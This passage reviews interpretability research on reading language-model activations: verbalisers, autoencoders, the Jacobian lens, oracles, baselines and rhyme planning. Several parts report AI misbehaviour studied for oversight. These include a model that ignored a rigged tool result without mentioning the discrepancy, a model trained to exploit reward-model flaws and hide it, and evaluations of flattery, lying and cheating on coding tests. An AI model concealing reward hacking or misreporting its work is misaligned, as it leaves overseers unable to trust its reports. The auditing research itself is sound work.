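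*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) uses a test that, unlike these, scores a description against the continuation. A judge sees only the description of the state at the end of a prefix and has to pick the true next 32 tokens from ten candidates. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. If the wrong candidates are about other subjects, a description of the prefix's subject could be enough to identify the right one.

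### False claims and hidden codes

Descriptions often make false claims about the text. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. In a typical error, the description of a text about Korean historical records names a specific source that the text never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

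True claims are more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The second pattern is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions for recurring themes. They established both patterns on claims about the input, which they could check, and nobody knows whether they hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

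Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the descriptions carried information beyond its ordinary meaning. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, then gave the altered versions to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but that also removes ordinary information.

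These checks make a code based on exact wording or order unlikely. They are less likely to detect a code in the false claims, because a paraphrase or translation preserves those claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* suggests such a code as a possible explanation for how mostly false descriptions can produce good reconstructions. If the verbaliser tends to invent the same kind of detail for the same kind of text, the reconstructor can learn what each invented detail indicates, although a reader who took the details literally would be misled.

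### Later words and later languages

Some descriptions mention what the target model later writes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, and steering with an edited description changed the rhyme in about half of the attempts. The correct forecast is weak evidence of what the state encodes, though, because a person could guess "rabbit" from the carrot and the rhyme.

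In two cases from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions are harder to explain as guesses from the text. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the reply's language well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, these references began before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

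The descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found such data, which confirms the cause and means that the later text depended on something in the weights that an ordinary reader of the prompt would not know. The descriptions seem to be more about the user's native language than about the reply. The model could have learned from the faulty data to infer that language and answer in it, which requires a belief about a hidden variable but no plan for particular words.

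The five transcripts were chosen because the switch had happened, so they can't show how reliable the warning is. To measure that, the researchers would need to count how often descriptions mention Russian when the reply stays in English. The mentions of Russian may also have come partly from the verbaliser itself. Anthropic usually starts its autoencoders from early versions of Claude models, so a verbaliser could have learned the same spurious association from the same faulty data.

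In the other case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. An independent method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the final answer more than the feature for the tool's 492.

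Here the model had computed part of its later text well before writing it. A reader of the transcript could also do the sum, but would have to know that the model would ignore the tool. The case looks like pre-caching, but circuit sharing could also produce an early answer if the same weights compute sums wherever a problem appears. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive. Anthropic covers both cases in its system card for the model.

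A more systematic test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditing agent with an autoencoder but no access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents with other tools for reading activations succeeded less than 3% of the time. However, the verbaliser had started as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about these flaws. It could have recognised a suspicious response and supplied the motive from memory, as the verbalisers of Li and colleagues did with invented biographies.

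### A calculation in a single pass

In June 2026, two researchers tested whether descriptions can also reveal how a model reached an answer when it wrote down no working. They had three open models immediately answer about 900 problems from school mathematics competitions, and used the released autoencoders to describe each model's state just before the answer. The table gives the results for Gemma-3-27B on the 123 easiest problems.

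| What the description contained | 45 correct answers | 78 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, possibly among others | 84% | 47% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% |
| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to the answer | 76% | 14% |
| A reasonably coherent line of reasoning | 16% | 1% |

In one of the best cases, the problem asked for the slope of a line through two points, and the description gave the right formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. Llama-3.3-70B had results similar to Gemma's, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did much worse.

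The target model's wrong answers are a better test than its right ones, because a verbaliser that has recovered the problem can reach the right answer by solving it, but can't predict an unusual mistake that way. Few descriptions seemed to explain a mistake. One that did was for a problem whose answer was 6, to which Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561. But Claude Opus guessed the same mistake without the description.

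The reconstruction error can't show whether the reasoning in a description is real. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent ten descriptions for each problem without seeing any activations, and the best of the ten produced reconstructions as good as those from the verbaliser's own description. The autoencoders were also too imprecise to track the details of a calculation. One problem asked how many cans of soup a dollar would buy, and the researchers varied the price. For all three models, the average activation across these versions was closer to each version's original activation than the autoencoder's reconstruction was.

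The verbaliser may also miss the answer because the target model has not yet computed it at the layer being described, which is about two thirds of the way through. In a tentative check with little data, probes on Gemma's last layer predicted the first token of its answer about 80% of the time, but probes on the autoencoder's layer did no better than always guessing "1", which was right 35% of the time.

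More training on the same objective may not help. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar evaluation on Qwen3-8B and counted how often descriptions mentioned a plausible solution method. The count rose early in training and then fell, even as the rebuilds kept improving. They suggest that reasoning details contribute too little to the rebuild, so the verbaliser replaces them with details that contribute more.

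### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, also needs no labelled answers, and it has no verbaliser that could solve problems or invent details. It lists the words that a state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. To do this, it assigns each vocabulary token a direction in the activations and ranks each token by how strongly the state points along its direction.

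The directions for layer ℓ come from a matrix of averaged effects. If h_ℓ,t is the state at position t and h_final,t′ is the final-layer state at the same or a later position t′, the matrix is

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Each entry of the matrix J_ℓ gives the average effect of one number in the earlier state on one number in the final state. The lens then applies the model's own final steps:

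lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ changes nothing, which assumes that all layers store information in the same form. Correcting for the differences makes earlier layers readable, although the lists are still mostly noise in the first third of the model.

Because J_ℓ is an average over many prompts, the words near the top of a list are those the state would tend to make the model say across many contexts, though the model may never say them in this one. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the response. Both words would count as errors if scored against the continuation, but they correctly describe the model's progress through the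 task. The researchers also got qualitatively similar results when they counted only effects on the immediate output, so the useful content of the lists doesn't depend on measuring effects on later text.

The main evidence for the lens comes from suppressing these word-related directions in the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the model could then still write fluently and understand its input, but struggled with more complex reasoning. The lists also contained conclusions that the text did not state, such as that some code had a bug or that suspicious search results were an attempt to manipulate the model. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lists included "secretly" and "trick".

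A training experiment links these directions to things the model might say later. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lists. Removing the corresponding representations undid most of the improvement. Training the model on a reply it would rarely give had changed its representations and behaviour before the point where it would give that reply.

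The lens outputs only single tokens, so it would not show "New York City" as a unit. In the last few layers, its lists switch to predictions of the next token, like those from the logit lens. A list that contains "Russian" does not show whether the word refers to the user, the subject of the text or the language of the coming reply.

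## Do activations add anything to the text?

A verbaliser can describe a target model correctly without finding anything in the target's activations beyond the prefix. It can recover the prefix from the activations (text inversion) and answer from that, or it can answer from facts it learned in its own training. To find out what a verbaliser is doing, researchers need tests in which these shortcuts give a different answer from a faithful reading.

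### Answering without the activations

Li and colleagues started with a benchmark that Pan and colleagues, among others, had used to show that verbalisers work. Each item pairs a snippet of text, such as "Balearic islands. Paella is a characteristic", with a question about its subject, in this case the dish's country of origin. Other questions are about currencies, athletes, products and constellations. A verbaliser trained on the LatentQA data received the activations of all the snippet's tokens, while a transplant received only the last token's activation. The text-only baseline, an ordinary copy of the same model, received the snippet and the question.

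With Llama 3, the trained verbaliser and the text-only model both averaged 0.64. With Ministral, a model of similar size from another company, the verbaliser averaged 0.61 and the text-only model 0.68. The transplant scored much lower, at 0.38 with Llama 3 and 0.27 with Ministral. The scoring method probably lowered the text-only model's results, because an answer counted only if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens, and an ordinary chat model often fills those with introductory text.

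This comparison shows that the benchmark doesn't require activations, so a high score isn't evidence that a verbaliser has found something the text lacks. But equal scores don't prove that the verbaliser relies on the text alone, since two readers can get the same score in different ways.

Li and colleagues next tested text inversion alone by training a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations at layer 15. With the activations of every token, the model recovered new texts almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording. With only the last token's activation, the best score was 13, although the rebuilt text often kept the form of the original. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

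They then gave an ordinary Llama 3 the rebuilt text and the question. With text rebuilt from all the activations, the model again averaged 0.64, so text inversion could account for the trained verbaliser's whole score. With text rebuilt from a single activation, it averaged about 0.3. Transplanting the same activation into one layer gave an average of about 0.1. The transplant's higher score of 0.38 came from inserting the activation into each of Llama's 32 layers in turn and counting a success if any output was right.

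The wording of the question also affects a verbaliser's answer. When Li and colleagues rephrased the questions without changing their meaning, the trained verbaliser's accuracy fell by 0.044 on average, and one rephrasing cut its accuracy on the food questions by as much as 60%. Adding a wrong suggestion, such as "The official currency must be" followed by the wrong currency, lowered accuracy further. An auditor who asks a leading question may therefore get the suggested answer, whatever the activations contain.

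### Invented people

Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of invented biographies, to separate the target's knowledge from the verbaliser's. It describes 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. They trained target models on 500 generated biographies and interviews per person. They then took activations from the prompt "My name is", followed by a name, and asked the verbaliser about that person.

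The data has three versions. In the original, the facts suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, even the names and answers are made up, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The table shows how often the trained verbaliser for Llama 3 named the right country.

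| Facts the target learned | Facts used to score the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 0.03 |
| Shuffled | Original | 0.94 |
| Fantasy | Fantasy | 0.00 |

The text-only model scored 0.36 on the original version, half the verbaliser's score. Given the other rows, this gap is not good evidence that activations help. When the target had learned that Aziz was French, the verbaliser still gave the country that suited the name. In the shuffled version, which removes the link between names and facts, the verbaliser's accuracy fell almost to zero.

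Li and colleagues conclude that the verbaliser relied on its own knowledge. It may instead have reported associations encoded in the target's activations. The target also started as a Llama model, and had learned associations between names and countries before it was trained on the invented biographies. The experiment shows that the verbaliser did not report the newly learned facts, but it can't show which model's older associations the verbaliser reported.

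The fantasy version removes those associations as well, and the verbaliser, the transplant and the text-only model all scored zero on every question in it. But the target had learned the facts, since it completed sentences about these people with between 50% and 92% accuracy, depending on the kind of fact.

The transplant seemed to do better on the shuffled version, scoring 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games. To check whether this came from having 32 attempts at each question, Li and colleagues gave a text-only Llama 3 the same number of attempts. It scored 0.19 on both, so repeated guessing from a short list of popular sports and games probably explains most of the apparent success.

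A final experiment instead gave the verbaliser knowledge that the target lacked. The researchers made a larger fantasy world of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers per question, and trained the verbaliser on 160 of them. It then read the activations of an ordinary Llama 3 that had never encountered any of the 200. The activations therefore held no facts about these people to report, but the verbaliser was still right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question.

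This shows that a verbaliser can output a fact that the target has not learned. It is less clear how often the verbaliser was recalling facts about the named person. With ten possible answers, random guessing would be right at least 10% of the time, and the verbaliser had learned what the possible answers were. Before its training as a verbaliser, it recalled 97% of the favourite sports when asked directly, but in this test it gave the right sport only 26% of the time. Checking whether its answers match the facts about the named person more often than those about other people would separate recall from guessing.

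### Facts that only the target has learned

The verbaliser could have scored zero even if it used the activations, because they may not have contained the facts. A target model can retrieve someone's favourite drink when asked about it, without retrieving it while processing "My name is". In the larger fantasy world, a linear probe trained on the activations of a target that had learned the facts averaged only 0.25 on people it hadn't been trained on. The trained verbaliser averaged 0.24 on such people. Both scores are above random guessing, but they suggest that these activations contained little information that was easy to read.

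The fantasy words are also a problem because a verbaliser that had never encountered "Zephyrball" would get no credit for finding that the person plays a ball game. The shuffled version is fairer in this respect because its answers are ordinary words. Karvonen and colleagues also used shuffled facts in the test, described earlier, where oracles for open models scored 14% and an untrained verbaliser scored 5%. When the oracles chose between two answers, they clearly beat both the untrained verbaliser and one trained only on the LatentQA data.

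The altered models that Karvonen and colleagues tested could usually give these facts when asked directly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about them. This helps explain the low scores. However, 5% may be too low a baseline, because training also teaches an oracle to answer briefly with a plausible food or sport. Giving the trained oracle another person's activations would show how much of the 14% comes from such guesses.

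The secret-word models provide stronger evidence that verbalisers can read something other than the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the same text to three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different word. A verbaliser trained only on the original model produces a different answer for each copy.

Neither text inversion nor the verbaliser's own knowledge can explain the differences, because the text and the verbaliser are the same each time. The differences must come from the activations, and ultimately from the altered weights. But training a model on one narrow habit can leave a trace in its activations that is unusually easy to read. To reduce this problem, the developers of the secret-word models that Karvonen and colleagues studied made 90% of the training data ordinary chat. An aim acquired gradually during a model's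 main training might still be much harder to find.

### Reading another model's activations

Li and colleagues tested whether a verbaliser can read another model's activations by recovering the input text and answering from its own knowledge. Any verbaliser that recovered the snippet about paella could name Spain as the dish's country of origin. They trained Ministral to read activations from Llama 3, but it averaged only 0.08 on the benchmark, compared with 0.64 when Llama read its own activations. It said paella came from Japan. The researchers acknowledged that inadequate training might explain the low score.

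*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) shows that better training can solve much of the problem. Its method adds an adapter, a small network that converts one model's activations into vectors that a second model can process as if they were words. The adapter first learns to produce vectors that let the second model reconstruct the text. Then the adapter and the second model learn to answer questions about the text.

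With this method, Qwen3-4B read Llama 3's activations almost as well as Llama did. Qwen scored 0.369 and Llama 0.379 on a measure of how closely their answers matched the reference answers in meaning. A Llama verbaliser trained with the LatentQA method to read Llama's own activations scored 0.370. The failure between Llama and Ministral therefore didn't come from a general limit on reading activations across model families.

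*Universal Activation Verbalizer* also tests the trained reader without activations. The reader still did fairly well on questions about things like topic and mood, because it had learned what such answers usually look like. It did much worse on specific facts and summaries, so it had been using information from the activations for these. As another check, the paper trains an adapter on activations paired with the wrong texts.

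These checks don't address text inversion. Another model wrote every question from the passage, so the passage contains the answers. The reader never sees the passage, but the first stage of training explicitly teaches the adapter to help rebuild it. If the reader mainly recovers the text, we would also expect it to succeed across model families, since both families can represent the same text.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) makes inversion an explicit step in its method. An inverter turns an activation into text without seeing the question, and the answer then comes from that text. The inverter therefore can't tailor its output to a leading question, and a researcher can compare the rebuilt text with the original. However, the answer can't use any information in the activation that the inverter fails to put into words.

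### Near-chance results and the replies

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* applies the released Qwen3 oracles to three tasks in which recovering nearby text should not help. They were at or near chance on all three:

- **Arithmetic:** the oracle had to predict the answer to a problem before the target wrote any of it. It gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
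- **Unmentioned flattery:** the target had changed its answer to suit the user's preference, and its written reasoning justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish this reasoning from an honest example.
- **Missing information:** the target was working on a logic puzzle that lacked a necessary fact. The oracle couldn't identify what the target was confused about.

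The oracles did better at explaining why a target was about to backtrack (abandon its current line of reasoning). But when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning, the results suggested that the oracles' correct answers mostly repeated keywords from the nearby text. When the researchers asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered mostly from its own knowledge.

The oracles also had some successes. When someone slightly altered a target's activations, they could detect the change before it affected the target's text. Because the text contained no sign of the change at that point, this is good evidence that the oracles read the activations. However, detecting a change that an experimenter has added is easier than finding a conclusion that the model has reached by itself.

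Bauer and colleagues replied that the poor results were partly due to the scoring. In the flattery test described earlier, the oracle's tendency to answer "No" held its accuracy to 0.50, but ranking the responses gave an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC also depended less on how they worded the question.

The reply shows that the oracle had information that its one-word answers didn't reveal, but it doesn't show where that information came from. A model's written reasoning can reveal flattery even when it never mentions the user, for example by presenting one side's arguments too generously. Scoring a text-only reader by ranking on the same responses would show how much of the 0.83 required activations. The reply also doesn't explain the arithmetic results, where the oracle had to produce a number rather than choose between two words.

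The other reply concerns how many activations the oracle receives. On a backtracking task, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20 it matched Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text, and with 50 it did better. They argue that the reason for backtracking may be spread over many tokens. But more activations also make the text easier to recover, as the jump in BLEU from 13 to 95 shows. The oracle's training may also have helped, because it had been trained to answer such questions and the model reading the text had not.

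A fairer comparison would train the text reader as well, and Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project. They trained a copy of the model on the same objective, but gave it all the text up to the relevant point instead of activations. It did about as well as the oracle. They mention this only in a footnote and say they are too uncertain about the result to treat it as strong evidence. They write that if the result held on every task, oracles would be no better than text readers for monitoring, but oracles could still show what a particular activation contains or help researchers compare models.

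### Asking the model itself

A copy of the target has the same weights, so it can recompute all the target's activations by reading the full prefix. Researchers can also train the copy to answer questions about its own behaviour. *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* (Bai et al., 2026) compares this kind of self-report with activation oracles on a prediction task.

The researchers asked three models for stories, with prompts like "Write me a story about a lighthouse keeper", and used greedy decoding so that each prompt had one continuation. GPT-5.4 mini then wrote questions about each story, such as how long it was, what the characters were called and whether the lighthouse was old. The researchers balanced the answers so that always giving the same one would not score well. The self-reporting model saw the prompt, and the oracle received the prompt's activations.

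With Qwen 2.5 7B, a trained self-report and an oracle trained on the same task did about equally well, and both were only slightly better than their untrained versions. With Qwen3 8B, the trained self-report did best, and with Gemma 2 9B the two methods were again close. Inserting activations therefore gave no clear advantage over letting the model read the prompt. The untrained model also had some success when it received activations, without being trained to interpret them. This suggests that part of the score came from guesses based on what stories are usually like.

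Bai and colleagues also looked for forecasts in the descriptions written by a natural language autoencoder. They collected descriptions for every token of the story prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B, had a judge model extract predictions, and discarded those that only repeated the prompt. Of the remaining predictions, 60.8% matched the story. This is impressive for a method that wasn't trained to forecast, but the result needs a baseline. A prediction that a story about a lighthouse keeper will include the sea is likely to be right whatever the activations contain. To measure the activations' contribution, the researchers could have had a model write predictions from the prompt alone, or scored the same predictions against stories from similar prompts.

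The methods also disagreed about what would happen. The autoencoder's descriptions left more than 95% of the benchmark's questions unanswered. When the researchers turned the autoencoder's predictions into questions for the other two methods, the trained self-report scored 47.7% and the trained oracle 27.3%. Researchers therefore can't use one method's predictions as the correct answers when they test another. The disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, and each may pick up different information.

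In a separate test, these researchers asked whether Qwen 2.5 7B recognised that it was being evaluated. One of their oracles cited the "structured format and specific layer mention" as the reason for its answer. Those words describe the oracle's own prompt, which contains a layer number and a row of placeholders, rather than the conversation it was supposed to read. The released oracles, which had more varied training, did not make this mistake. The mistake shows that a verbaliser's prompt can cause false findings, as can the target's text and the verbaliser's knowledge.

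*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* found a clearer advantage for self-report. It used Qwen3.6-27B and five evaluations of behaviour such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tests. The questions were about responses the model had already written. The table shows how well each method ranked cases with the behaviour above cases without it.

| Method | What it receives | Mean AUC |
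|---|---|---|
| Self-report in a separate "observer" role | Transcript, with the target's weights | 0.907 |
| External model, no special training | Transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | Activations | 0.796 |
| Ordinary follow-up question to the target | Transcript, with the target's weights | 0.776 |
| Two larger models with the observer's training data | Transcript | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The oracle did slightly worse than a capable model that only read the transcript, and the observer did better than both. To test whether the observer's advantage came from its training data, the researchers trained two larger models on the same questions and answers about Qwen. These models did much worse than the observer, so the researchers conclude that access to the target's internals helps.

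That conclusion is plausible, but the gap between 0.907 and 0.684 probably exaggerates the benefit. The external model scored 0.828 without special training, so the two trained models were not the strongest text readers available. When the methods could reason in writing before they answered, the observer only roughly matched the external model. The observer also reads the whole transcript, so its success doesn't show that a verbaliser could get the same information from a few copied activations. The result suggests that if internal information is useful, the target's own weights may be a better way to get it.

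### Questions that the text leaves open

A good enough reader could answer most of these tests from the text alone. With fixed weights, the activations can't contain information about the continuation that the prefix lacks, so verbalisers are most useful when the answer also depends on something about the target model that the reader doesn't know. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compares questions that can be answered from the transcript with one that can't.

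For the first kind, a generator wrote a true account of a conversation and then several false ones that differed in one or two claims. A judge model had to rank the true account highest using the transcript, an autoencoder's description or the output of another reader. Some accounts look more believable than others even without evidence, so Denamganaï also measured how well the judge did with evidence from the wrong conversation. If perfect performance is 1, the gain is

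gain = (score − shuffled score) / (1 − shuffled score)

For example, a judge that scored 0.7 with the right evidence and 0.4 with shuffled evidence would have a gain of 0.3/0.6, or 50%. Judges that read the transcript had gains of 92% to 100%. With the autoencoder's descriptions, the gain was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The gain was 19% with an activation oracle's output and at most 7% with the logit lens. The oracle answered one general request without seeing the candidate accounts, so specific questions might have produced a better result.

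The descriptions were much more useful for identifying the conversation they came from than for telling a true account from a close false one, because they gave the general subject but usually not the details that separated the two. A test with unrelated wrong answers could therefore make a reader look far more reliable than it is.

The other kind of question was whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The transcript shows the hint and the answer, but not what the model would have answered without the hint. Denamganaï determined this by rerunning the model without it. A judge that has the right answers can use a shortcut, because a wrong answer that matches the hint was probably caused by it. The evaluation therefore also included question sets that removed this shortcut.

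A linear probe found the hint's effect in both models' activations. The autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges could recover little about its effect from any verbaliser's output. So the activations contained the useful information, but the verbalisers failed to express it. A reader trained only on the text might still predict part of the effect by learning which questions the model finds difficult, so a text-only baseline would be informative even here.

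### Controls for a sound study

Researchers need a strong text-only baseline before they can credit activations with a successful prediction. The baseline should receive all the text the target had processed, including its written reasoning, and should have the same training examples and scoring as the activation reader. An untrained chat model that runs out of tokens before it answers is too weak. A baseline that is a copy of the target tests whether activations copied from the target are more useful than the text to a model with the same weights. Comparing that copy with a different model trained on the same examples helps show what access to the target's weights adds.

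Researchers also need to replace the activations and see whether the reader's answer changes. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, for example, calls for tests with no activations to become standard. What a change in the answer shows depends on the replacement:

| Replacement | What a suitable change in the answer shows |
|---|---|
| No activations | The reader is not answering from the question alone |
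| Activations from another prompt | The reader uses information about this prompt, which may be only its text |
| Activations from the same words after different earlier text | The reader uses more than the words at those positions |
| Activations from an altered model given the same text | The reader uses information about the target's weights |

AObench uses the same words after different earlier text. This doesn't rule out text inversion, because attention can carry information about the earlier text into the activations. Only the last comparison holds the whole text constant.

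Testing whether activations add anything to the text requires a target model that has learned a fact or behaviour the verbaliser has not. Li and colleagues suggest using models with different training cut-off dates, or collecting prompts to which the target and the verbaliser give different answers. A verbaliser that switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations is probably reading them. The test also needs evidence that the activations contain the information. Researchers can check that the target gives the answer when asked and that a probe can recover it from the same activations.

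The questions should not be answerable from the prefix alone. As suggested earlier for training oracles, researchers should discard questions that a trained text-only reader can answer and questions whose answers change when the target writes its continuation again.

These controls can be combined in the earlier example, where one model always answers "tea" and another always answers "coffee". Researchers would train both from the same original model, mix in plenty of ordinary data, and give both the same prompts. They would train the reader only on the original model. A text-only reader with no information about which model it is reading can't be right more than half the time on average. If the activation reader is right 80% of the time, and its answers switch when the researchers swap the two models' activations, the extra accuracy must come from the activations.

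## Does the model use what the reader finds?

A reader can find information in a hidden state that the model never uses. To test for use, researchers change the state while the model is writing and check whether the later text changes. Rhyming couplets suit this test because the first line determines the sound of the second line's last word, but the model has to write several other words first. If the model uses a rhyme stored at the end of the first line, changing the state there should change the last word of the second line, about eight tokens later.

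Rhymes are also easy to score with a pronouncing dictionary. Researchers can change a line's sound while hardly changing its meaning, for example by replacing "fright" with "fear".

### A rabbit at the line break

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

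The researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" to 25 other poems. The model ended the line with that word 70% of the time, even though it usually didn't rhyme. In the carrot poem, a similar change had an effect only at the line break.

This is good evidence of planning in the causal sense, because the same features influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the Plan?* that the evidence is a few examples from a closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it. They and several other groups have since tested models that anyone can download.

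### Reading the rhyme in open models

Ma and Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. As a control, they first had three models continue passages of ordinary text from the Pile, and trained linear probes to predict the token each model would write a given number of positions later. The probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens it was no better than that of a unigram model, which ignores context and predicts the most common tokens.

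For the couplets, the models completed 1,200 first lines written by Claude, and the probes were used to predict the last word of the second line. That word came eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better than probes had predicted ordinary text eight tokens ahead. They also did better than probes at the words of the second line, even though those words are closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, the line-break probes' largest advantage over a probe at the second line's first word grew from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 27-billion one. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the line-break probes had a clear advantage in the largest models but not in those with up to 8 billion parameters.

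The control shows that linear probes usually can't predict the exact word eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, so something about couplets makes this possible. States in ordinary text may still contain information about what follows, since that word is often hard to predict even from the whole passage.

The couplet result doesn't establish a plan either, because anyone who sees "fright" in the first line can guess "night". Ma and Rui did not train a text-only reader, but their probes at the first line's last word come close to one. These probes did well from the earliest layers, where the state contains little besides the word itself. Attention may copy the sound of that word to the line break without any later computation using the copy.

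### Replacing the state

To find out whether anything does read it, Ma and Rui used activation patching:

1. Run the model on a first line that ends in "fear", and save the hidden state at one position and layer.
2. Run it on the same line ending in "fright", and replace the state at that position and layer with the saved one.
3. Let the model finish the couplet, and check whether the second line rhymes with "fear".

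The researchers used five pairs of words with similar meanings, such as "grief" and "pain", and sampled 20 completions per pair for each layer. Patching the state at the last word of the first line worked in most models. In one case, the model followed a line ending in "fright" with "and hoped that someone would appear".

Patching at the line break worked in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. It worked best at layer 33, where 63% of completions used the new rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The rate varied from 40% to 90% between word pairs. In the same model, patching the last word worked in the early layers but stopped working at around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. Information about the rhyme seems to move from the word to the line break at that depth.

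Another version of the experiment replaced the state at every layer at once. The table shows how often the second line used the new rhyme.

| Model | State replaced at the last word | State replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The clearest examples of information that a reader can find but the model doesn't use come from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Probes predicted the rhyme well from the hidden states at the line break, but replacing all the hidden states at that position had almost no effect on the rhyme.

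The 63% figure is probably a little too high, since it comes from the best of 62 layers and only five word pairs. But a second method gave the same pattern. Ma and Rui computed the average difference between states for two rhymes and added it to the state at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B this produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40, while in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it again had no clear effect.

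The experiment measured only whether the last word took the new rhyme, and the listed prompts already include the first two or three words of the second line. The result therefore shows that Gemma-3-27B uses the state at the line break to rhyme, but not that it chooses the line's earlier words to suit the rhyme.

### Five attention heads

To find out how the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui ranked attention heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word of the first line. Three heads gave that word at least 95% of their attention. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, and replacing the top three together had almost none. When the top five were replaced, the model produced the new rhyme 46% of the time.

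A stricter test isolates the information that travels from the last word through these heads. The researchers first ran the model on the "fright" line with only the last word's state replaced, and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then reran the original line, replacing only those heads' outputs with the recorded ones. This produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole state. Doing the same with random sets of heads or with the model's feed-forward parts had no effect.

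The 90% is a rough estimate because it comes from only five word pairs, and its confidence interval extends above 100%. Adding more heads lowered the rate, to 32% with fifteen. Even so, the experiment identifies a specific route by which the rhyme reaches the line break and affects the later text.

### How the other models rhyme

The other models can rhyme without using the state at the line break because the first line stays in their context, where attention can retrieve "fright" when it is needed. Hanna and Ameisen traced this process in Qwen-3 models, which write most of the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, which provides the rhyme's sound in time for the last word.

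They tested this account by strengthening those features near the start of the second line. In all but the smallest model, the rhyme then came, on average, more than two words early, and the models sometimes wrote several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing the features made the models much less likely to rhyme.

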